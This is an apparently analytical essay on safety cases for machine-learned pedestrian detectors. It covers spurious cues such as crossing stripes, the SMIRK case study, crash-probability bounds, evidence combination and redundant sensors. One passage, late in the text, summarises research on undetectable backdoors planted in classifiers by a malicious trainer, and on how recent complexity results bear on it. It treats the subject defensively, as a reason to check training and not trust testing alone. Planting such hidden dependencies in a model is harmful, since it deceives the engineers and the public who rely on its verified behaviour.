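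Finding 27 of 30 supports a detection rate of at least 76% with 95% confidence. To see what this is worth, suppose that after dealing with the two confirmed cues, the team considers it equally likely that the detector does or does not rely on another one. If a repeat of the search finds nothing, and d is its detection rate, the remaining probability is

$$\frac{0.5\,(1-d)}{0.5\,(1-d)+0.5}$$

when false alarms are rare enough to ignore. This is 19% for d = 0.76, but 44% for d = 0.2, the rate at which Li and colleagues' agent found both of two interchangeable cues.

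The calculation assumes that the search finds real cues as often as planted ones. People choose the planted cues, so these tend to resemble cues people already think of. The entry should therefore give the detection rate for each type of cue, and a reviewer should pay most attention to the lowest rate.

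## What do published perception safety cases say about spurious cues?

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the most detailed public safety case for a pedestrian detector. It covers SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator, and includes the code, the data and a complete AMLAS argument. The argument contains no claim, requirement or test result about spurious cues, so it has no counterpart to Sn2, which records the stripes test, or Sn3, which records the search for unlisted cues. It contains enough numbers, however, to work out what the case would have revealed if the detector had relied on a spurious cue.

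### Requirements and data in SMIRK

SMIRK's ODD is deliberately simple. The car drives on a rural single-lane road between green fields, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. A radar first finds an object ahead. If the car would reach the object within four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector looks for a person in the camera image. If it finds one, an out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the detected region resembles the training data. The car brakes only if the detection passes this check and a final plausibility check.

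The top requirement is that SMIRK brakes if and only if it is about to hit a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues divide this into two requirements on the learned component, which must identify pedestrians and reject input that does not resemble the training data. They add numerical limits, such as at most 7% missed pedestrians within 50 metres, and four robustness requirements. The first is that the component performs as required in every situation within the ODD. The other three are that it identifies people regardless of their upright pose, size and appearance. Those three concern the person, so only the first could cover a cue in the surroundings, and it is too general to prompt anyone to test for such a cue.

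The 20 data requirements follow the four AMLAS criteria. For relevance, the images must show a road from the vehicle's camera position, in an environment that matches the ODD. For completeness, they must cover the environmental conditions, types of pedestrian, walking speeds, viewing angles, distances from 10 to 100 metres, partial occlusion and the effects of system failures. The balance requirements concern gender, age and the presence of negative examples.

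The team argued relevance by reviewing the scripts that generated the images and inspecting a sample by hand. It argued completeness by plotting the distances to the pedestrians, the positions and sizes of their bounding boxes, and the colours in the images. The plots would reveal a missing distance or an image taken at night, but they do not show what else tends to appear with a pedestrian.

The simulator had eight human figures, each of which walked the same 616 routes, and five geometric shapes, each of which moved along 20 routes. The team developed the detector on three adults and a cylinder, and verified it on a woman in business clothes, a child, a male road worker, a cube and a pyramid. Using different figures for development and verification guards against a detector that has memorised a particular figure. However, the scenery is not independent, because both sets of images show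 the same kind of road and fields.

### A monitor that rejects the road worker

Engineers who had not developed the model tested it on 208,884 verification images:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
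| Five-frame windows with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as specified, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets all its requirements, but this is doubtful for the requirement in the last row. The specification allows two or more misses in up to 1% of the windows, but the test report applies a limit of 3%, and the result with the monitor lies between the two.

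The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error indicates an unfamiliar image. In the verification data, the monitor removed every false alarm caused by a geometric shape, but it also rejected 2,762 correct detections, all within 50 metres. This raised the number of misses at that range from 165 to 2,927.

In the breakdown by type of pedestrian, 2,546 of the rejected detections were of the road worker, the only man in the verification data. Since all the figures walked the same routes, he should appear within 50 metres in about 29,000 images. His miss rate at that range is therefore about 9%, above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they call the most troublesome group, but not for the worker.

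The likely reason is his clothing, because the monitor's training images contained only people in casual and business clothes. If so, the combined system relies on clothing, which has no bearing on whether a shape is a person. This could be serious because once the monitor rejects an object, it keeps rejecting that object in later frames.

Tests of the whole system did not reveal this problem. In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK always braked at the first opportunity and avoided 23 collisions. Only four encounters involved the road worker, so the tests provide little evidence about a fault that affects 9% of his images.

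### If SMIRK's detector used a cue from the simulated scene

SMIRK's developers came across one shortcut, which was to treat any object on the road as a pedestrian. Of the development images, 98.02% show a pedestrian, 0.23% a cylinder and 1.75% no object. Pedestrians therefore appear in 99.8% of the images that contain an object, so a detector using this shortcut would be right almost as often as one that recognised pedestrians. Borg and colleagues report that adding the cylinder images was essential for the detector to distinguish pedestrians from basic shapes.

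The cylinders did not fully solve the problem. In the internal tests, the detector alone reported a person in about 430 of the 4,095 images within 80 metres that showed no pedestrian, roughly one in ten. The official figure for the same tests is only 0.42% false positives per image, because most of the images counted show pedestrians. The team treated these errors as unfamiliar input for the monitor to reject, so the safety case does not discuss what the detector had learned.

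A cue that causes missed pedestrians would have been harder to notice. Suppose the detector recognises people partly by the contrast between their upper bodies and the green fields. The verification images have the same fields, so the results in the table would not change, nor would the breakdowns by distance, walking speed, sex and age. The 25 simulated encounters vary the person, the route and the speeds, but not the scenery. The monitor couldn't catch these misses either, because it examines an image only after the detector has reported a person.

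Within SMIRK's ODD, this reliance would be harmless because the fields are always there. It would become dangerous if someone extended the ODD to streets with buildings, and Borg and colleagues suggest using SMIRK to study such extensions. They acknowledge that the simulated scenes hardly vary, apart from moving clouds, and that how to specify negative examples for simulated data is an open question. With a simulator that supports other scenery, the team could easily run a counterfactual test by repeating the same route with the same figure in front of a different background.

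A monitor like SMIRK's would have mixed effects on the zebra-crossing detector. It checks only the area around the reported box, because an earlier version that used the whole image could not distinguish shapes from people. It might therefore reject a false alarm on an empty crossing. But if most people in the monitor's training images have stripes around their feet, it might also reject a person the detector correctly found on bare asphalt.

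### Requirements borrowed from a crossing

SMIRK adapts most of its requirements from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, a 2020 study by Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) quotes three steps of that study's reasoning. The vehicle must stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. The detector must therefore determine the pedestrian's position to within 50 centimetres, so the data must include a sufficient range of the environmental factors in the ODD.

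SMIRK keeps the 50-centimetre limit and the requirement to perform in all situations within the ODD. It also reuses the study's accuracy requirements: every pedestrian must have a correct label, and each bounding box must contain the whole person and be at most 10% larger than necessary. Borg and colleagues replaced "sufficient" in the completeness requirements with more specific wording, such as the "complete range" of environmental factors. They also added requirements on walking speed and viewing angle.

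A system that only has to detect people at crossings can rely on stripes with little danger, for the same reason that SMIRK can rely on green fields. That reliance becomes dangerous if a team reuses the trained detector on other streets, so the team would need an additional requirement about road markings. SMIRK applied requirements written for crossings to a rural road, but its detector was trained from scratch, so it could not inherit a reliance on stripes.

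### From missed frames to crashes

Salay and colleagues do not mention spurious cues, but their template has a natural place for them. They wanted to connect a detector's error rate to the vehicle's crash rate, a step they found missing from earlier safety cases. For each hazardous scenario i, such as approaching a stopped car, the template multiplies three bounds:

$$P(\text{crash}_i)\le c_i\,m_i\,e_i$$

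Here e is how often the scenario occurs, m is the probability that it contains a dangerous sequence of perception errors, and c is the probability that such a sequence ends in a crash. The template then divides m according to perception-only conditions, which make errors more likely without affecting how the vehicle drives:

$$m_i=\sum_j P(\text{dangerous sequence}\mid i,j)\;P(j\mid i)$$

Examples of a condition j are rain, poor light and the arrangement of objects in the scene.

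The case study concerns a lidar detector in a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. The tracking software drops a vehicle after the detector misses it in nine consecutive frames, and another five frames without braking can cause a crash. A sequence, which has at most 55 frames, is therefore dangerous if the detector misses the vehicle in at least 14 of them. The detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and in 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. Allowing for sampling error, the upper bounds on these rates are 6.7% and 11.0%.

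If misses are independent, the probability of a dangerous sequence is at most 0.001% in ordinary scenes and 0.2% in crowded ones. Crowded scenes are rare and had the lower measured miss rate, but they contribute almost 90% of the combined bound because the team had so few frames of them. The final bound is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame, or one crash in about 126 hours of driving at ten frames per second. Even a careful calculation can therefore give a bound that is far too weak to be useful.

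For the pedestrian detector, "no crossing near the person" could be a perception-only condition, with its miss rate taken from G3.1. If misses were independent, a 6% miss rate would give a dangerous sequence in about three encounters in a million. That estimate is far too low if the lack of stripes makes the misses occur together. Salay and colleagues recognise this problem for unusual-looking cars, which a detector may miss in frame after frame, and they allow a different formula for each condition.

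They also count it as an advantage that the template's structure depends on the task and not on the detector, so the team only has to update the measured error rates after retraining. For spurious cues this is a weakness, because the retrained detector may rely on a different shortcut and need a condition that the template doesn't include.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, reused the template with conditions they learned from data. They ran a YOLOv5 detector on BDD100K, a public collection of driving images, and grouped the images by eight attributes: weather, type of scene, time of day and five measures of image quality, which gave ten groups. The method classified the detector as unreliable in two of the groups, and Salvi and colleagues excluded both from the ODD. One of the excluded groups consisted of dark images of city streets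 on clear nights.

This approach can find a combination of conditions that no engineer suspected, but only among the recorded attributes. None of the eight attributes describes what is near the object, so the approach could not find a group such as "pedestrians away from crossings". Adding a crossing label to each image would be a small change, but the groups would still show only the conditions in which the detector fails, not why it fails.

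The resulting bound was 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per frame, more than 2,000 times the bound in the original case study, partly because the calculation treats a single missed frame as hazardous. Salvi and colleagues also used the learned groups as a monitor during operation. Within the reduced ODD, the monitor caught none of the hazardous misses in the test data.

### Persistent failures in lane detection

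Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues at York have since worked through the step from vehicle requirements to model requirements in more detail, for a car that keeps to the centre of its lane on a US highway (*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, 2025). They do not discuss spurious cues, and use "spurious" for lane markings that the model reports but that do not exist.

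The probability that their vehicle leaves the safe area must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour. From this they derive that the estimated position in the lane may be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for at most 143 consecutive frames. They require the model to have an accuracy of at least 0.889, a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995.

Shahbeigi and colleagues write that failures caused by particular inputs, blind spots or gaps in the dataset can persist with certainty until someone fixes them. Developers must therefore eliminate such failures rather than rely on probabilistic guarantees alone. Any reproducible failure during validation invalidates the earlier assumptions and sends the team back through the safety process. This reasoning applies directly to spurious cues: a detector that reliably misses a certain pedestrian whenever the stripes are absent would be unacceptable by this standard,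 even if its average miss rate were low.

A model of how errors persist over time gave a maximum error rate of 2.7% per frame, but the final requirement allows 11.1%. Shahbeigi and colleagues justify the difference by citing validation results and safeguards elsewhere in the system.

Published perception safety cases treat robustness by dividing the ODD into partial domains, such as sunny and rainy weather, and applying the performance requirements to each. To keep the number of domains manageable, experts leave out attributes they consider irrelevant to the model, such as air temperature, and document the omissions. This can exclude spurious cues, which are by definition irrelevant to the correct answer. For example, an expert who asks what a pedestrian looks like may well leave out zebra crossings, which the model might use to detect pedestrians. Experts would do better to ask what the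 model might use, and the documented omissions would be a good place to look for candidates.

### Frameworks from developers

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that relies mainly on documents about the development process. It was tried out on the driving software of Wayve, a British company whose single neural network learns to perform the whole driving task. The framework divides the argument by development phase, by step within each phase, and by factors such as people, tools and methods, and a full case has at least 150 parts.

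Chen and colleagues address dataset quality by pointing to the dataset properties in ISO/PAS 8800 and asking for a report from a separate scoring method. The published requirements worksheet lists evidence such as validation reports, change logs and audits, but has no row on the features that the network uses. Their notation includes defeaters, so a safety team could enter D1 without changing the framework. The team would have to reword G3.1 and G3.2 to refer to whether the vehicle brakes, however, because a network that goes directly from images to driving may not report pedestrians.

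The 2021 safety case framework from Aurora, another self-driving company, covers the entire development process. According to Salay and colleagues, its claims are high-level and do not cover individual components. A typical claim at the lowest level is that the systems engineering process is appropriate for safety-critical design. A claim about stripes would have to go at least one level lower, in an argument about the detector.

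### The missing argument, written out

The zebra-crossing detector's team could add the fragment below to its safety case. It uses the goals and evidence from earlier sections, and the new numbers are invented. Two details address problems in the published cases. Context C3 includes the monitor because SMIRK's monitor discarded correct detections. Defeater D4 covers misses that persist from frame to frame because such misses undermined the independence assumption in the crash calculation.

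**The claim and its scope**

- Goal G3, reworded: In the ODD described in C1, the detector's reliance on each listed cue stays within the limit for that cue, and the detector meets its miss-rate target where the cue is absent.
- Context C2: The list gives each cue's definition, levels, origin and limit. It contains stripes, traffic lights, lowered kerbs, bus stops and the two cues that the search in Sn3 confirmed.
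- Context C3: "The detector" means one trained version with a fixed threshold, together with any monitor that can suppress its detections.
- Strategy S2, under G3: Argue over each cue separately, and then over cues that can replace each other.

**Sub-goals and evidence for the stripes**

- Goal G3.1: The detector misses at most 3% of the pedestrians within braking distance who are away from crossings.
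- Solution Sn4, under G3.1: In a targeted test, the detector missed 50 of 2,500 independently sampled pedestrians away from crossings.
- Goal G3.2: Removing the stripes from a scene, with everything else unchanged, raises the miss rate by at most half a percentage point.
- Solution Sn2, under G3.2: In 3,000 independent pairs of daytime images, replacing clear stripes with asphalt changed no detection of an adult.
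- Assumption A2, attached to G3.2: The detector responds to an edited street as it would to a real one.
- Goal G3.3: Removing the stripes and the traffic light together raises the miss rate by at most half a percentage point. The team has no evidence for this yet.

The other cues on the list need similar sub-goals.

**Open doubts**

- Defeater D1, attached to the step from Sn1 to G2: The detector may owe its test score to a cue that nobody has listed. Sn3 reduces this doubt, and a named person must decide whether to accept what remains.
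- Defeater D2, attached to the step from Sn2 to G3.2: The test did not include children, night scenes or faded stripes. This stays open until the team has tested them.
- Defeater D3, attached to G3: Retraining may produce a different shortcut. The team must repeat the tests and the search for every new version.
- Defeater D4, attached to the step from G3.1 to G1: The detector may miss the same person in every frame, so a low miss rate per image may not prevent a collision. This stays open until the team has tested whole encounters.

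## Can the combined evidence be sufficient?

The argument fragment for the zebra-crossing detector combines several kinds of evidence, yet D1, the doubt about unlisted cues, stays open. A safety team could respond in three ways:

- The measurement view: The team does not need a claim about cues, because a failure rate measured in representative operation already includes the harm from every cue.
- The sceptical view: No evidence can be sufficient, because there is no limit to the number of unlisted cues.
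- The risk-based view: The evidence only has to be good enough for the risk, and several imperfect lines of evidence can achieve this together.

### Measuring the failure rate instead

Suppose the detector misses someone because the road has no stripes. A test in representative traffic counts this miss even if nobody knows the reason, and it would also count a miss caused by a cue that nobody has listed. The other evidence in the argument tree can cover an unlisted cue only after the cue has been found.

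This works well for G2, because a sample of 10,000 pedestrians is large enough to measure a miss rate of 3%, but collision rates have to be far lower. Suppose that missed detections may cause at most one collision with a pedestrian in 10 million hours of driving. This is a modest demand, since 100,000 such cars that each drive 500 hours a year would still hit five people a year. By the rule of three, the team needs 30 million hours without a collision to be 95% confident of meeting the target. A hundred test cars driving ten hours a day would take 82 years to cover those hours. A single collision during the test would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours.

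*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes the same problem for a flight computer with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or over a million years. If n copies run in parallel, the expected time until the first failure is 10¹⁰/n hours, which is still 114 years for 10,000 copies.

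They also examined whether engineers could repair faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. For six test programs, they fitted a curve to the falling failure rate and calculated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result with Bayesian statistics. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

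$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 30 million hours without failure, the chance of another 30 million is only 50%. Littlewood and Strigini add that someone who wants a 50% chance of a million hours without failure, but tests for only a thousand, must practically believe before testing that the system will achieve this. Most of the confidence then comes from other evidence, which the measurement view was supposed to make unnecessary.

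A fleet of 10,000 cars would take 300 days to drive the 30 million hours. But such a fleet carries customers on public roads, so people are exposed to the risk before the evidence is available. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025), which describes how BMW assured its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, calls relying on field testing alone the "approval trap".

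### A failure rate belongs to one environment

Even a perfectly measured failure rate applies only to the conditions of the test. Butler and Finelli's calculation assumes that the probability of failure per input stays constant. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same product can have very different reliability in different environments, and that engineers have no method for converting a reliability figure from one environment to another.

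Spurious cues make this problem worse because, by definition, their link to the label can break. The detector described earlier misses 1.2% of pedestrians where 4% of them are away from crossings, but it would miss 3.0% where 40% are.

It is possible to put a limit on such changes without naming any cue. Let P(i) be the probability of scene i during the test and P′(i) its probability later, and let F(i) be 1 if the detector misses the pedestrian in scene i and 0 if not. If no scene becomes more than k times as common, then the new miss rate m′ is at most k times the old rate m:

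$$m'=\sum_i P'(i)F(i)\;\le\; k\sum_i P(i)F(i)=k\,m$$

In the example, people away from crossings become ten times as common, so the limit is 12%, while the actual rate is 3.0%. The limit is loose, but it also holds for unlisted cues. It fails for scenes absent from the test, because no finite k covers them. A team that relies on measurement therefore still needs a reason to believe its results will hold when the surroundings change, and evidence about cues is part of that reason.

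### Why no evidence can rule out every cue

The sceptical view starts from the logical form of the no-cue claim. Let C be the set of all spurious cues, L the listed ones, and R(c) the statement that the detector relies on cue c. The claim is

$$\forall c\in C:\ \neg R(c)$$

while even perfect tests establish only

$$\forall c\in L:\ \neg R(c)$$

The evidence does not establish whether the detector relies on cues outside L. For any finite set of test images, a different detector could give the same outputs while relying on a cue that the images do not vary. Experiments by D'Amour and colleagues show that this is more than a logical possibility.

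Finite tests can't prove that a detector relies on no spurious cues, because it can meet an unlimited range of situations. The same is true of conventional software, bridges and medicines, which people accept on evidence that falls short of proof. A safety case has to show that the risk is acceptable, so the amount of harm matters more than the number of cues. If the detector misses 1.2% of pedestrians in a test, all spurious cues together, listed or not, account for at most that 1.2% under the test conditions. The dangerous cues are those triggered by conditions that were rare or absent in the test and become common later, such as a new kind of road surface.

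A harder case is a supplier who wants to deceive the team. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can give a classifier a hidden dependence that no efficient test can detect. The assumptions are that no efficient method can forge digital signatures or solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and about hidden groups in random networks. "Efficient" means running in polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

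Two developments in 2026 could have undermined this result. In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to find out whether a logical formula can be true. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by two computer scientists, gives the new running time for formulas with n variables as roughly

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

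This is faster than the hypothesis allowed but far slower than polynomial time, and the algorithm doesn't carry over to every problem of similar difficulty. A proof that P equals NP would refute all the assumptions, but Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) reports that the question was still open on 3 December.

In November, Anthropic published quantum algorithms for lattice problems. They exploit algebraic structure that only some lattices have (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*), and they don't threaten the encryption systems now in use. The lattice assumption of Goldwasser and colleagues does not need that structure. For unstructured lattices, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, reports no better attack and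 says that other findings strengthen their theoretical basis. The algorithm in Hu's *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from $n+o(n)$ Samples* (2026) solves a problem on unstructured lattices faster than exponential time, but its running time of $2^{\Theta(n/\ln\ln n)}$ is far from polynomial. The results based on signatures and lattices therefore stand. Neither Anthropic's algorithms nor Hu's algorithm attacks the hidden-group problem.

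The theorem matters less for accidental shortcuts, such as crossing stripes in footage filmed at crossings. Nobody has deliberately hidden these cues, and ordinary searches do find them. The theorem does mean that a team can't clear a detector or backbone from an untrusted supplier by testing alone. It would have to check the training, including the random numbers, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that control over those numbers can be enough to plant a hidden backdoor.

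### Burton's four categories of evidence

The risk-based view asks whether the whole body of evidence makes it likely enough that the system meets its acceptance criterion. Burton divides the evidence into four categories and argues that none is typically sufficient alone:

| Category | Example for the pedestrian detector | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement of the failure rate | Miss rates in Sn1 and Sn4 | Very low rates and changed environments |
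| Impact of insufficiencies in the model | Stripes test in Sn2, search for cues in Sn3 | Unlisted cues, and the effect on real roads |
| Measures during operation | A radar that can also trigger braking | Pedestrians whom both sensors miss |
| Measures during design | Training data without a link between stripes and people | Whether the trained model still uses stripes |

Burton joins them in a formula. For each property k of the model, such as its detection rate away from crossings, E_k is the measured result and VT_k the target. OT_k is the share of the remaining errors that the measures during operation catch, and DC_k is the share that they must catch. If λ is the failure rate of the system and AC the acceptance criterion, the argument is

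$$\bigwedge_{k=1}^{n}\big(E_k\ge VT_k\ \wedge\ OT_k\ge DC_k\big)\ \Rightarrow_{ind}\ 1-\lambda\ge AC$$

Measures taken during design have no separate term, because their effect has to appear in the test results E_k. The subscript "ind" marks the implication as inductive, so the left side makes the right side likely but does not guarantee it. Burton calls this step a "leap of faith" and wants it to be as small as possible.

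For the pedestrian detector, the leap contains at least four assumptions:

- The list, together with the search in Sn3, has found every cue that could cause many collisions.
- The detector reacts to edited streets as it would to real ones.
- The streets in operation resemble the streets in the tests.
- Miss rates per image lead to collisions at the rate that the team has calculated.

Writing the assumptions down makes the leap smaller only if the team then supports each one. The trial with a dummy on removable stripes could support the second. For the third, the team could compare the share of people away from crossings in the test data with a count on the streets where the vehicle will drive. The first assumption has the weakest support. Burton also expects that developers of many applications will be unable to make a convincing argument until they demand less of the model, for instance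 by restricting where it operates.

### Looking for reasons to doubt

Confirming evidence can accumulate without narrowing the gap between what was tested and what the safety case claims. A hundred more tests showing that the detector ignores stripes in daylight would not show whether it ignores faded stripes at night. In eliminative argumentation, the team therefore looks for every reason why a claim could be false and gains confidence in the claim as it refutes those reasons.

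Chen and colleagues describe Assurance 2.0, a framework developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, in which each step of a safety case's argument can carry defeaters and a side claim that states why the step is valid. The step from Sn1 to G2 might have the side claim that cues accompany pedestrians as often in the test images as on the road. D1 is a reason to doubt this claim. A reviewer can then ask what would refute D1, instead of asking in general whether the test was good.

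The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement. Strictly, this is unattainable for D1, because discovering another cue would be credible new information, so D1 remains a residual doubt. Counting defeaters doesn't help, because a team that has closed nine out of ten may have left the most dangerous one open, and it could improve its score by adding trivial defeaters that are easy to refute. Chen and colleagues themselves say that managing residual doubts and measuring confidence are among the framework's remaining weaknesses.

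### Putting a number on confidence

Subjective logic expresses an opinion as three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. A standard rule converts r observations in favour and s against into

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

The search in Sn3 found 27 of 30 planted cues, which gives a belief of 0.84, a disbelief of 0.09 and an uncertainty of 0.06. Finding three out of three would give a belief of only 0.60 and an uncertainty of 0.40, so the method accounts for sample size as well as success rate. But the uncertainty depends only on the number of observations, so it would still be 0.06 if the planted cues had nothing in common with real ones.

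Cheng and colleagues found a related problem with Dempster–Shafer theory, another method for combining degrees of belief. In their example, the boxes that a detector draws are enlarged so that each covers the whole pedestrian. The premises are that the training data faithfully represent the ODD and that the enlarged boxes cover the labelled boxes in those data. With full confidence in both, the calculation can give full confidence in the conclusion, even though the argument omits a necessary premise, that the labelled boxes cover the actual people. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the calculated confidence is only an upper bound. An argument that omits the premise about unlisted cues would have the same fault.

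A cautious way to deal with an incomplete opinion is to assume the worst about the missing part. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, study an expert who makes a claim about a system's dependability without being certain of it. Suppose an expert is 95% confident that the detector misses at most 0.1% of pedestrians, and has no opinion about how it performs in the remaining 5% of probability. The worst case for that 5% is that the detector misses every pedestrian, so the probability of missing the next one could be as high as 0.95 × 0.1% + 5%, or about 5.1%, almost all of which comes from the expert's doubt.

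Testing excludes such extreme cases, and conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) combines test results with prior belief. An assessor states only the prior belief that the evidence supports, and CBI fills in the rest of the prior as pessimistically as possible. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies CBI to self-driving cars because road testing alone would need an infeasible number of miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports that even limited prior knowledge can support useful conservative claims.

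Suppose the claim is that the detector fails to find a pedestrian in time in at most one of 1,000 encounters away from crossings. The team has built eight earlier detectors in the same way, and all of them achieved a failure rate of one in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini give the expected probability of another success after n successes in n attempts as (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.9 for n = 8. The team therefore starts out 90% confident that the new detector also achieves one in 10,000.

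In the worst case that fits this belief, the failure rate is exactly one in 10,000 with a probability of 0.9, and just above one in 1,000 with a probability of 0.1. After N encounters without a failure, the confidence in the claim is at least

$$\frac{0.9\,(1-0.0001)^N}{0.9\,(1-0.0001)^N+0.1\,(1-0.001)^N}$$

This reaches 95% at N = 830, whereas the rule of three requires about 3,000 encounters. If the team started with a confidence of 50%, it would need about 3,270. The reduction comes entirely from the prior belief, which a spurious cue could undermine. If the team trained all nine detectors on the same images, they may share a shortcut. If the first eight were used only in a city where almost everyone uses crossings, their record provides little evidence about other streets.

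Littlewood and Strigini are also sceptical about how much such combinations achieve. A good record with earlier products followed by a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, but they do not think the improvement is dramatic, and there is no convincing measure of how similar a new product is to the earlier ones. CBI is therefore more realistic for a target of one in 1,000 encounters than for one collision in 10 million hours.

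### When the evidence shares a blind spot

Several imperfect lines of evidence are most valuable when they fail for different reasons. In the pedestrian example, many would fail for the same reason, because they start from the same list of cues. The team uses the list to balance the training data, choose which edits to test and define subgroups such as people away from crossings, so all three steps miss any cue that is not on it.

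Let ℓ be the probability that a harmful cue is on the list, and let d_j be the probability that line of evidence j reveals a listed cue. If the lines are otherwise independent, the probability that all of them miss the cue is

$$(1-\ell)+\ell\prod_j(1-d_j)$$

Suppose that the list contains 80% of all harmful cues (ℓ = 80%) and that each line of evidence reveals 95% of the listed cues. Each line then finds 76% of all harmful cues. If the lines were independent, two would both miss a given cue 5.8% of the time, and three would all miss it 1.4% of the time. The correct figure is about 20% in both cases, because every line misses the cues that aren't on the list. More tests from the same list can't bring it below 20%, so the team would gain more from finding cues another way.

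Separate lists reduce the problem but don't remove it. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which several teams wrote the same program independently. Using the versions together improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. One explanation is that some inputs are difficult for every team, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

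Cues may differ in the same way. Suppose that half of them are easy, so that each of two searches finds 95% of these, and half are hard, so that each finds 45%. Both searches find 70% overall. Independence would mean that both miss 9% of the cues, but the actual share is

$$0.5\times0.05^2+0.5\times0.55^2=15\%$$

A faint trace of image compression is hard for an engineer to imagine, for a captioning model to describe and for an image editor to remove.

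The team can look for shared causes by tracing each piece of evidence back to its images, people, software and list of cues. Where two pieces have the same origin, it should count them as one or change one of them. Test images from another city would help, as would analysts who have not seen the list of cues. A second neural network would not necessarily help. The survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) lists the effect of redundant models on safety as an open question.

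### A narrower operating domain

If the evidence does not support the detector's use on all city streets, the team can narrow its claim. BMW's system operates only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, where pedestrians are rare. The team for vehicle V could exclude streets where many people cross the road away from crossings, or lower the vehicle's speed limit there.

To rely on a restricted ODD, the team must show that the restriction removes the dangerous situations. An ODD of "streets with zebra crossings" would not remove them, because people also step out between parked cars on those streets. A count of where people cross would be better evidence than a map of the crossings. The vehicle must also recognise when it is about to leave the ODD and respond safely, and it should not depend on the same detector for this.

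The team needs separate evidence for a lower speed. The braking distance at 30 km/h is only 36% of that at 50 km/h, so the detector has more frames in which to find the person. The extra frames help little if the detector misses the same person in every frame, so the team has to test entire encounters at the lower speed, as D4 requires.

### A second sensor

Radar doesn't register white paint, so it is a natural complement to a camera that may rely on stripes. Werling and colleagues illustrate the potential gain with three sensors, at least two of which must detect a pedestrian before the car brakes. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 people. Bayesian estimates of their miss probabilities are p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. If they fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is

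$$p_1p_2+p_1p_3+p_2p_3-2p_1p_2p_3\approx1.1\times10^{-5}$$

To support this number by testing the combined system, the developers would need about 100,000 successful stops, or 100 times as much data.

Werling and colleagues state that independence is an assumption for a first analysis, and the result depends heavily on it. If two sensors fail for the same reason in one encounter in 10,000, for example because a van hides the person from both, the failure probability is about ten times as high as under independence. A sample of 1,000 encounters has less than a 10% chance of containing such a case. Butler and Finelli make the same objection about redundant software, arguing that no feasible experiment can justify assuming independence at extremely low failure rates.

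At more modest rates, the team can measure the dependence between the sensors' misses. In Sn4, the camera missed 50 of 2,500 people away from crossings. Suppose the radar also misses 2% of people overall. If its misses were independent of the camera's, it would be expected to miss one of those 50. If it misses five, the two sensors together miss 0.2% of people instead of 0.04%. With the other 45 detected, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the radar detects at least about 80% of the people the camera misses. The team should use this figure as OT_k in Burton's formula, rather than the radar's overall detection rate.

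The way the system combines the sensors also matters. In SMIRK, the car brakes for an object on the radar only if the camera model confirms that it is a person, so the radar can't make up for a miss by the camera. For the radar to compensate, it must be able to trigger braking without the camera. The team then has to show that this doesn't cause too many false alarms.

### Checks while driving

Ullrich and colleagues describe out-of-distribution monitors, such as the one in SMIRK, as checks that can warn during operation that an assumption of the safety case no longer holds. If the monitor flags unfamiliar input, the system can slow down or stop.

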